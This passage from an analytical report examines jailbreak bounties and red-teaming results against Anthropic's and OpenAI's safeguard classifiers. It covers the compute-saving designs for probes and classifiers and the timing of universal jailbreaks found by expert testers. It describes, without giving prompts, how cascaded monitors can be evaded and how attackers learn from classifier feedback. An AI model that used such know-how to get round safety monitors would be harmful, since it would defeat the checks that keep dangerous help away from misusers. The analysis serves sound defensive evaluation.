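The prizes might explain part of this, because they may have attracted better attackers on the third day. But even counting only from that day, the chance is $(2/5)^4$, or about 2.6%. Anthropic has not said how the hours were spread over the week. Participants would have had to spend at least 47% of their hours on the last two days for the chance to reach 5%, which is possible but would be a large late rush.

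This evidence comes from all four wins together. The one universal jailbreak had a 29% probability of falling on the last two days by chance, so its date alone is almost no evidence.

Attackers could have learned in several ways. They got an immediate verdict on every answer, and the classifiers never changed, so whatever someone discovered about them stayed true. Participants may also have told each other what worked. There is a less interesting explanation too, which is that clearing eight levels takes time even for someone who never gets any better at it. Suppose that each of the 339 people passes levels one after another at a steady average rate of three a week. The chance that a given person has cleared at least eight by day $t$ is

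$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{7}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!},\qquad \mu=\frac{3t}{7}.$$

Under this model, about 1.2% of participants, or four out of 339, would have won by the end of the seventh day, which matches what happened. Only 0.17%, or about half a person, would have won by the end of the fifth. Late wins should therefore be expected if partial progress accumulates, even without any improvement in skill. The model is crude because the levels surely differed in difficulty. It also fits a universal jailbreak badly, since such a jailbreak should not need separate work on each level.

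Either way, later hours were more productive than earlier ones, which greatly affects extrapolation. If wins came at a constant rate, a second week would have produced about four more. The model in which people work through the levels predicts more than 80. Real participants get bored or stuck, so the true figure would probably have been much lower, but the first week's results can't rule out either forecast with much confidence. Once somebody has worked out how the system behaves, the average of 3,700 hours per success may be a poor guide to how long the next one will take.

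The better results at the end of the week support the claim that strong optimization defeats safeguards, because a search gets stronger when it learns more from each try, and people trying things at random would have no reason to improve. However, participants in the bounty also got feedback, over a much longer period, and found no universal jailbreak apart from the one that Anthropic's deployment mistake made possible. If they were also learning, they did not learn enough to beat a stricter system on a longer list of questions.

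### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI ran two contests of its own that year, both on biological and chemical questions. The first tested ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution applied the safeguards it reserves for models that can. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, then added a fast classifier that flags conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that checks whether an answer is safe to show. It also bans users who make such requests and patches the jailbreaks it learns of.

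*Agent bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to all ten questions, starting from a fresh chat. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. Applications opened on 17 July and testing began on 29 July. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of biology red teamers and considered applications from others with relevant experience, who had to submit a 150-word plan. Everyone had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

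OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same prizes and entry conditions for GPT-5, with testing from 16 September. It also required that the winning prompt not trigger OpenAI's moderation. This makes the contest more like a real attack, in which the attacker risks losing their account. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process, and its staff reviewed and banned every active red teamer. In Anthropic's challenge, by contrast, participants could trigger the classifiers for a week and still continue.

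OpenAI's requirement of a single prompt is also stricter, at least as worded, than Anthropic's requirement of a prompting strategy, which allows the wording to change with each question. A jailbreak could therefore count as universal in Anthropic's contest but not in OpenAI's.

No results from either of OpenAI's 2025 rounds seem to be public. The bounty section of the system card for GPT-5.5, a later model, explains why OpenAI runs such a programme but not how earlier rounds ended. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions from ten to five and also reports no results from 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000. That might mean that nobody had won and the company wanted to attract more effort, or that winning entries were useful enough to pay more for.

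OpenAI called the bounty public in its system card for ChatGPT agent, though only selected researchers could enter. The company later called such contests "private bug bounty campaigns" in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*.

A bounty with no published result is weak evidence, because OpenAI was likely to stay silent whether or not somebody won. If somebody won, OpenAI would have reason to patch the flaw and keep the details quiet, and the winner could not talk. If nobody won, the company might have wanted to announce it, but it might equally have said nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI would have published the result 10% of the time if somebody won and 30% of the time if nobody did. Silence would then be 90% likely after a win and 70% likely otherwise, or only about 1.3 times as likely after a win.

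An announcement that nobody had won would mean little without the number of hours spent trying. Assuming a constant rate of success, 60 hours without a win would show only that a universal jailbreak probably takes at least 20 hours to find, while 6,000 hours would raise that minimum to 2,000. An announcement of a win would also need to state the hours, the pass mark, and whether the patch held.

OpenAI has published more about other tests of ChatGPT agent's safeguards. Before launch, it had 16 experienced red teamers with relevant doctorates attack early versions. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed each of these or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which bypassed some layers of safeguards but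 not all. It concluded that the system seemed more resistant to biology jailbreaks than other models it had tested in comparable ways. By the same calculation as above, 40 hours without a universal jailbreak sets a lower limit of only about 13 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, which had privileged access, found universal attacks that OpenAI says it patched.

OpenAI accepts in its system card that someone may discover a previously unknown universal jailbreak after launch. The company considers this risk low enough because such jailbreaks should be hard to find, users who look for them may be banned, and it expects to learn of public ones and respond. It also expects that causing serious harm would take weeks or months of persistent use, which would give it time to act.

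## Later versions of Anthropic's classifiers

After the February challenge, Anthropic kept redesigning its classifiers and paying outsiders to attack each new version. Cunningham and colleagues, all Anthropic employees, compared four versions in a paper accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference.

The oldest version, which red teamers beat with four universal jailbreaks, had separate input and output classifiers. Anthropic then tried a single classifier that reads the question and answer together, and after that a two-stage system, in which a classifier that uses little compute selects conversations for one that uses more. In the production system, the first stage is a small predictor that reads the guarded model's internal activity. All four versions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

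### Reading the answer with the question

An output classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that depends on the question. Without the question, nobody can tell whether "Use half as much the second time and leave it overnight" is advice about bread dough or about something dangerous. Attackers of the oldest version got answers that looked harmless by themselves but were useful to the person who had asked for them. They also found requests that showed the input classifier little sign of harm until the model began to answer.

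Anthropic's solution was the exchange classifier, a language model that reads both sides of the conversation. It checks the question alone, then rechecks the whole exchange every few tokens as the answer grows. It can reuse its computation on text it has already read, which limits the extra work of rechecking. The company's ordinary input classifier worked well once it was given the answer too, so Anthropic did not need a new kind of training.

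In each bounty, participants tried to get answers to eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as a high-risk finding if, on more than five of the questions, it gets answers with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's. Participants made 13 such findings in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. One of the two was universal, answering all eight questions, and took 100 hours to find.

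This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading the question. The oldest version used a small model to judge the answers, while the exchange classifier used the larger Claude Haiku 3.5, and Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers were more robust. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little, because in the earlier research the system's robustness depended mostly on the classifiers.

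Putting a larger model on every answer also raised the computing cost of the safeguards by half.

### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to have an expensive classifier read all of them. In the two-stage system, a cheap classifier reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. If the cheap classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ of traffic goes on to the expensive one, the average cost is

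$$c_1+f\,c_2.$$

Anthropic's first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Setting the second stage's compute, $c_2$, to 1 gives an average total of $0.33+0.10$, or about 0.43. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total, matching the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

The low-compute classifier sends the conversations it flags to a second check instead of blocking them. It can therefore flag a tenth of all conversations, a rate that would make a blocking classifier unusable, so Anthropic could set it to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal red-teaming data.

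The system blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, so a harmful exchange gets through if either one misses it. This is the reverse of the Swiss cheese model of defence-in-depth, in which a harmful exchange has to get past every layer. If the cheap classifier missed 1% of harmful exchanges and the expensive one missed 5%, independently, the two-stage system would miss about 6%. If each could block by itself, they would together miss only 0.05%, but would also block far more harmless traffic. Adding the cheap classifier therefore saves money but can't make the system more robust than the expensive classifier alone.

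The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. More than half of this saving came from newer models and better engineering, since the updated compute-intensive classifier used about a third as much compute by itself.

### Using the guarded model's own activations

The cheap classifier now accounted for most of the bill, so the next step was to make it nearly free. As a language model processes each token, every one of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The guarded model has to compute these anyway to write its answer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

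$$p(y=1\mid x_{1:t})=\sigma\!\left(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the exchange up to token $t$, and $y=1$ means the exchange is harmful. The list $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers at that token, $W$ contains the weights, and $b$ is a constant. The total inside the brackets is called a logit, and a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

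As with the original output classifier, each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so ordinary training makes the probe suspicious of innocent openings that sometimes lead to harmful answers. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They averaged the logits over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not condemn an exchange, and they weighted the penalty at each token by how suspicious the probe already was. With $\bar z_t$ as the averaged logit, the loss is

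$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

A token with an averaged logit of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of a token with an averaged logit of −3. The probe can therefore give the innocent opening of a harmful exchange low scores with almost no penalty, as long as it scores later tokens high. If it raises one confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, that false alarm receives nearly all the weight. This weighting suits a system in which a single alarm can stop an answer.

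The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by people whose attempts were not in the training data. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the classifier in the two-stage system that uses less compute and almost as well as the one that uses more, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

A combination of the probe and the expensive classifier did better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. One plausible reason is that the guarded model has to understand a disguised request in order to answer it, so its activations may reveal a meaning that an outside reader would miss. In the production system, whenever the probe passes an exchange on, the final score is

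$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

For example, a probe logit of 2 (88%) and a classifier logit of −1 (27%) combine to 0.65 (66%), so a high probe score can outweigh a low classifier score. But the classifier only runs on exchanges the probe flags, so an attacker who can evade the probe throughout a conversation doesn't have to evade the classifier.

### What the defender saved

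The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic and uses almost no compute, so by the formula above the production system's compute per exchange is about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the two-stage system. This nearly eightfold reduction is in line with what Cunningham and colleagues measured.

| System | Guarded model | Compute for safeguards (oldest version = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
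| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. If the exchange classifier increased the compute needed to run the model by about as much as Sharma and colleagues' 2025 system did (23.7%), the production system increases it by less than 1%.

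The production system's refusal rate comes from a trial on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting 1 December 2025, in which the classifiers flagged one query in 2,000. Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals must be lower. The rates for the four systems come from different periods and different models' users, so small differences between them mean little.

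These savings help defenders because cost is one of the main reasons to leave a safeguard weak or switched off. A company could not have sold the prototype that survived the 2024 bounty, but it can easily afford a system that adds 1% to its computing costs. It could also spend part of the saving on a larger classifier or on checking more traffic a second time.

### How firmly the counts rank the four systems

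The savings would not be worthwhile if the cheaper systems were easier to break. The table below shows the results of the bounties, with 95% ranges added using the same method as for the February challenge.

| System | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries (95% range) | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 4 | 27 hours (mean of the universal ones) |
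| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) | 1 | 100 hours (the universal one) |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) | 0 | 33 hours (mean of all high-risk findings) |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 0 | 30 hours (the only finding) |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but the ranges overlap, and a true rate of 15 per million would fit all four. If the systems were equally hard to break, chance would produce differences at least this large about 27% of the time.

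There is somewhat better evidence that the oldest version was weaker than the rest. Participants made 13 findings against it and 8 against the three newer systems combined, even though those three together received more queries. If all four had been equally robust, the oldest would have had 13 or more of the 21 findings only about 4.5% of the time. The counts provide almost no evidence about how the three newer systems rank in robustness.

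The claim that the defence came to use less compute without becoming weaker depends on how the production system, with one finding, compares with the exchange classifier, with two. Measured robustness did not fall, but the 95% range for the ratio between their rates is so wide that the production system could be anywhere from a hundred times harder to break per query than the exchange classifier to eleven times easier.

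Even these ranges are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if every query were an independent draw, but queries come in long runs from a limited number of people, and someone with one high-risk jailbreak can often make another like it.

The discovery times are even harder to compare, because some are for universal jailbreaks and others are for all high-risk findings. Cunningham and colleagues note that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. However, that minimum comes from a single finding, while the oldest version's is the shortest of thirteen. The shortest of thirteen times will usually be lower than a single time, even if the two systems are equally hard to jailbreak.

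Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones with their rubrics. It stopped counting queries against a credit allowance, raised the top reward to $35,000, and added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The sample rubrics and uncounted queries should have helped attackers. But the lower payments for partial success may have discouraged people from submitting jailbreaks that worked on six or seven questions, which would have made the last two systems look stronger by the measure in the table. The published results don't show which effect was larger.

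### The bounty's zeros and the experts' successes

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage system or the production system. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The two-stage system's result of zero universal jailbreaks was the stronger of the two. If universal jailbreaks had been as common per query as they were against the oldest version, participants would have been expected to find about 3.3 in 569,000 queries, and the chance of finding none would have been about 4%. From those numbers alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system were much rarer. That may well be true for people who work the way bounty participants do, but the outside experts still found a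 universal jailbreak.

For one system, a weaker search found nothing and a stronger search succeeded, a small-scale case of what Garrabrant warned about. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many hours or queries the experts used, so we can't tell whether their tools mattered more than their skill.

Participants found no universal jailbreaks in the production system, but this is weaker evidence. At the oldest version's rate, they would have found only 1.1 on average in 198,000 queries, and none about a third of the time. Finding none in an estimated 1,736 hours implies that a universal jailbreak takes at least about 580 hours to find, assuming a constant success rate. Cunningham and colleagues thank three outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, for attacking "various versions" of the system, but do not say how well the production system withstood attacks by the kind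 of experts who beat its predecessor.

### Claude Fable 5 and cyberattacks

In June 2026, Anthropic applied the same two-stage design to harmful cyber activity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two versions of one model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. These include a probe that checks all traffic for harmful cyber activity and a classifier that reads whatever the probe flags. If they block a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead. Strict safeguards are therefore easier to tolerate, because a user whose harmless request is blocked usually gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none.

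In these tests, a jailbreak was universal if it unblocked most or all cyber tasks at once. The tasks included exploiting vulnerabilities and writing ransomware, and some required many steps. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

The largest test was a public bounty that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan, which organises red-teaming contests. By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, simpler task. By the constant-rate calculation, a universal jailbreak would take such participants at least about 330 hours. A private bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic then began paying its participants by the hour,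 partly to keep them from giving up.

The public bounty tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's, and only the private bounty tested Fable 5 itself. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants could not run highly automated attacks, because they had no direct programming access, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. These limits are serious because automated tools had helped outside experts beat the two-stage system.

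Anthropic ran its own automated attacker, built on a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training. The attacker could go back after a block and split a task into pieces. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their ordinary safeguards. Anthropic does not consider the 5% a sign of serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

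Specialists made more progress than the bounty participants. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, found one strategy that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser. The company had developed the strategy on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also spent about five days on a published automated method without finding a universal jailbreak. Another company, 10a Labs, tried for about 20 hours to get ransomware and failed.

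The UK AI Security Institute took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably to complete a whole task. It was still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released Fable 5, and it cautioned that the time spent did not measure how robust these safeguards were compared with others.

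Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but did not claim that they were unbreakable. Several days is longer than the 24 hours that Coral allowed a designer with the right mindset, but less than ten times as long. The company planned to respond quickly if somebody published a universal jailbreak.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The first serious consequence of a reported jailbreak came on 12 June, three days after release, when the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The jailbreak was not universal. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

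Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not explain the government's concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the Amazon finding in the same terms.

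Anthropic disputes that this was dangerous. When it repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

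Anthropic fixed the reported weakness by training a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. This shows that a defender can fix a known weakness in less than three weeks. That figure doesn't measure how the classifier handles techniques that are only similar to Amazon's, where Arbital's argument would predict trouble. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

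In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that government, outside and internal teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but that somebody would probably find one eventually. On 30 June, it still knew of none. Its strategy was to make universal jailbreaks hard to develop and other jailbreaks narrow, and to catch successful attacks by monitoring. To help with monitoring, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

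Whether the safeguards failed in this episode depends on the standard used. They held by the test that Anthropic had used since 2024, but the government acted on a much smaller failure. Anthropic complained that the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases if it were applied across the industry.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak's severity depends on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Universality in the older sense mostly means the number of kinds of task.

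### A new line between allowed and forbidden

Anthropic later relaxed some of these safeguards. On 7 August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were being diverted to a weaker model after an update. For the next model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that lets users have the model look for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them.

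In June, the Amazon researchers mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, which would not count as a jailbreak of Fable 5.1. A developer can lower its counts of jailbreaks and false refusals just by allowing more kinds of requests, so comparisons between versions need to account for this.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is weaker than Anthropic's June claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. On the draft severity scale, a jailbreak that unblocks nearly every cyber task could still rate below critical if it takes great skill to use or is hard for others to obtain.

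## Expert testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got further against Fable 5 in a few days than participants in the public bounty got in about 1,000 hours against similar safeguards. AISI's team routinely attacks safeguards, usually with the developer's cooperation, and reports the flaws it finds so the developer can fix them. The team measures a safeguard's strength by how long an expert must work to find a universal jailbreak.

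AISI uses more than one threshold for a successful attack. In its best-known comparison, published in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, an attack had to make the model comply with a high proportion of the harmful requests it was trained to refuse. AISI warns that a compliant answer isn't necessarily dangerous, because it can be wrong or too hard for a novice to understand. When AISI compares developers and subjects, it requires answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It doesn't publish a percentage for either threshold, so its results aren't exactly comparable to Anthropic's, which required half the detail on every question.

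### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI compared two unnamed models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first model and over seven hours to break the second. The two attacks worked about equally well. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the second one.

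The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. But the expert broke the first model with an already published attack and had to invent a new one for the second. The ratio therefore compares the time to look up an attack with the time to discover one. If, for example, the first attack had originally taken five hours to discover, discovering the second would have taken only about 1.4 times as long.

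Someone who wanted to misuse the first model could copy a published attack, so breaking its safeguards took them ten minutes, however long the attack had originally taken to discover. Making published attacks stop working is therefore a real improvement, but a fragile one. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak, breaking the second model's safeguards would take only minutes until the developer blocked the attack.

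AISI does not say whether the same company made both models. The government's phrase "between model generations" suggests a model and its successor, but AISI describes them only as two leading systems. If different companies made them, some of the increase may reflect differences between the companies rather than progress over six months.

Luck could also account for part of it, because each figure comes from a single search. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate per hour of work, the chance that one of two equally hard systems takes at least $x$ times as long as the other, in a direction chosen beforehand, is

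$$\frac{1}{1+x}.$$

For seven hours against ten minutes, $x$ is 42 and the chance is about 2.3%. The same assumption gives a 95% range for the true ratio of about 1.1 to 1,600. AISI presents the pair as an example, and striking pairs are easier to find among many tests. With five equally hard systems, there is about a 22% chance that the slowest search would take at least 42 times as long as the fastest. The constant-rate assumption probably exaggerates the role of luck, since search times should vary less when experts work methodically. Even so, the two times are better evidence that one system was much harder to jailbreak than that it was 40 times harder.

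### Differences between subjects and companies

In the talk where he described the two models, Davies also said that his team needed about five hours to get a single model to help with biological misuse, and about ten minutes to get it to help with other kinds of harm. Some of the latest models from different companies took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. He called time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

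The gap between subjects exists partly because companies build some safeguards for only one kind of request. A classifier trained to catch biological weapons content does not stop requests for help with fraud. AISI also says that some subjects are easier to guard because they have few legitimate uses, so a company can block them strictly without annoying many customers. Safeguards are uneven even within a guarded subject, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

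Companies differ in how much they spend on building and testing defences, and in which of their models they protect with the strongest defences. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recently released models.

This helps explain why people disagree about how hard jailbreaking is. Davies describes a model that looks very robust in its developer's report, but users quickly post toxic output from it online. Both impressions can be accurate, because the developer tested only the narrow subject it had worked to defend, and the users tried something else.

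An attacker can download an open-weight model and strip its safeguards, and the developer cannot patch that copy. AISI found that the safeguards on open-weight models failed much faster than those on well-defended closed models, and about as fast as those on closed models with weaker defences. Early evidence suggests that removing dangerous material from the training data can keep a model from learning a harmful skill, but AISI considers it unclear how precisely or how well this works in practice.

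### Investment or intelligence

AISI's data gives little support to the hope that smarter models would see through attackers and refuse them. AISI and Gray Swan, the company that later ran Anthropic's cyber bounty, held a public competition in which people attacked many models. AISI then plotted each model's resistance to a selection of those attacks against its score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was about 0.31 ($R^2$ = 0.097), so differences in GPQA score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies acknowledges that more capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but the differences were small compared with the increase from ten minutes to seven hours.

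AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into developing, testing and deploying them. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. It is based on how often a fixed selection of attacks succeeded across many kinds of request, whereas the timed tests measure how long an expert took to find one attack that worked throughout a subject. GPQA is also an imperfect measure of capability, and a low correlation with capability does not by itself show that effort and resources made the safeguards stronger.

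The gap between subjects is better evidence. When a model takes five hours to break on biology and ten minutes on other subjects, its general intelligence is the same in both tests, so something specific to biology must account for the difference. The companies' extra classifiers and training are the obvious candidates, though part of the gap may come from harmful biology requests being easier to distinguish from harmless ones.

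A more capable model can even be easier to attack. AISI points out that it may understand messages that a weaker monitoring model cannot, which gives an attacker a way to communicate with it undetected. A company that upgrades its main model but not its classifiers could therefore make its system easier to break.

Newer results from OpenAI are broadly consistent with AISI's view. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts with its external safeguards switched off, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. OpenAI credits new training aimed at robustness. Within the new family, resistance did not consistently rise with capability, as it should if capability were the main cause. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model, refused 87.5% of the prompts, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused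 only 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. It also built the prompts to defeat earlier models, which exaggerates how much the new ones have improved.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's best-known timings concern biology. In 2026, OpenAI published accounts of AISI's tests on cyberattacks, which companies had begun to guard against more heavily as their models got better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

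In the first of these tests, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many turns. According to OpenAI, an expert needed six hours to develop it. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to safeguards that were changed before release. AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI sent it had a configuration problem. OpenAI says that other outside red teamers helped confirm that later versions held up better against earlier jailbreak strategies.

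AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks that OpenAI tried to fix before the next round. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes "extensive grey box access", meaning that AISI could see part of the system's inner workings. Unlike real attackers, the testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the reasoning of the model that checks for dangerous answers, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

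AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of them got the model to complete long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact, judging by its scores on public benchmarks of offensive hacking.

That last finding weakens the defence because OpenAI's safeguards rely partly on the length of a serious cyberattack. The company reasons that useful help takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each turn will need exponentially more effort and get a less competent model. AISI's jailbreaks carried over from one step to the next and avoided both problems, much like the single universal jailbreak that made a ten-step project far more likely to succeed in the earlier calculation.

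By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. This roughly matches the prediction in Arbital's argument about patches.

A record of the time each round took would help show whether the fixes were making progress. Suppose a safeguard has $N$ holes that are equally easy to find, and the developer closes each one as soon as AISI reports it. If the first takes $h$ hours on average, the $k$th takes

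$$h\,\frac{N}{N-k+1}.$$

If there were five holes and the first took six hours to find, the next four would take 7.5, 10, 15 and 30 hours, and none would remain. With 500 holes, the fifth would still take only about six hours. OpenAI hasn't published the number of rounds or how long each one took. Finding a hole in every round, "often within hours", suggests that there are many, but the times could also have been climbing from two hours to twenty.

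### Whether the cost is still rising

The published timings, including those for Fable 5, are too few and too varied to form a trend:

| System | Subject | What the jailbreak achieved | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | High compliance, with a public attack | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological misuse | High compliance, with a new attack | Over 7 hours |
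| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | Worked on every query OpenAI supplied | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyber | Answers to single questions, then some steps of an attack but no reliable whole task | A few hours, then about two more days |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some completing long tasks | Often within hours |

The first two rows of the table concern biology and the rest concern cyber, so the table could show two separate increases in the time needed for a jailbreak, rather than one steep rise that levelled off at several hours. AISI's ten-minute figure for subjects outside biology dates from 2025. If those subjects included cyber, which Davies didn't specify, then the six hours for GPT-5.5 is about a 36-fold increase in that subject within roughly a year.

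The effort needed to find a jailbreak seems to have stayed about the same from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and it estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. AISI still needed only hours to find a jailbreak. The amount of activity blocked is a poor guide to the effort an attacker needs, because most of what a stricter system catches may come from people who were not trying hard to get past it.

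AISI may also have had better access the second time. OpenAI describes the grey-box access for GPT-5.6 in detail but doesn't describe AISI's access to GPT-5.5. Seeing the classifiers' verdicts lets a tester learn more from every refusal. If that made the search five times faster, AISI would still have needed six hours to break a system that had become five times harder for an outsider to break.

Testers also improve between tests. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he expects attacks to keep growing more complex wherever determined adversaries are at work. AISI announced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If $D$ is the difficulty of a safeguard and $A$ is how much progress an expert makes per hour, the time needed is

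$$h=\frac{D}{A}.$$

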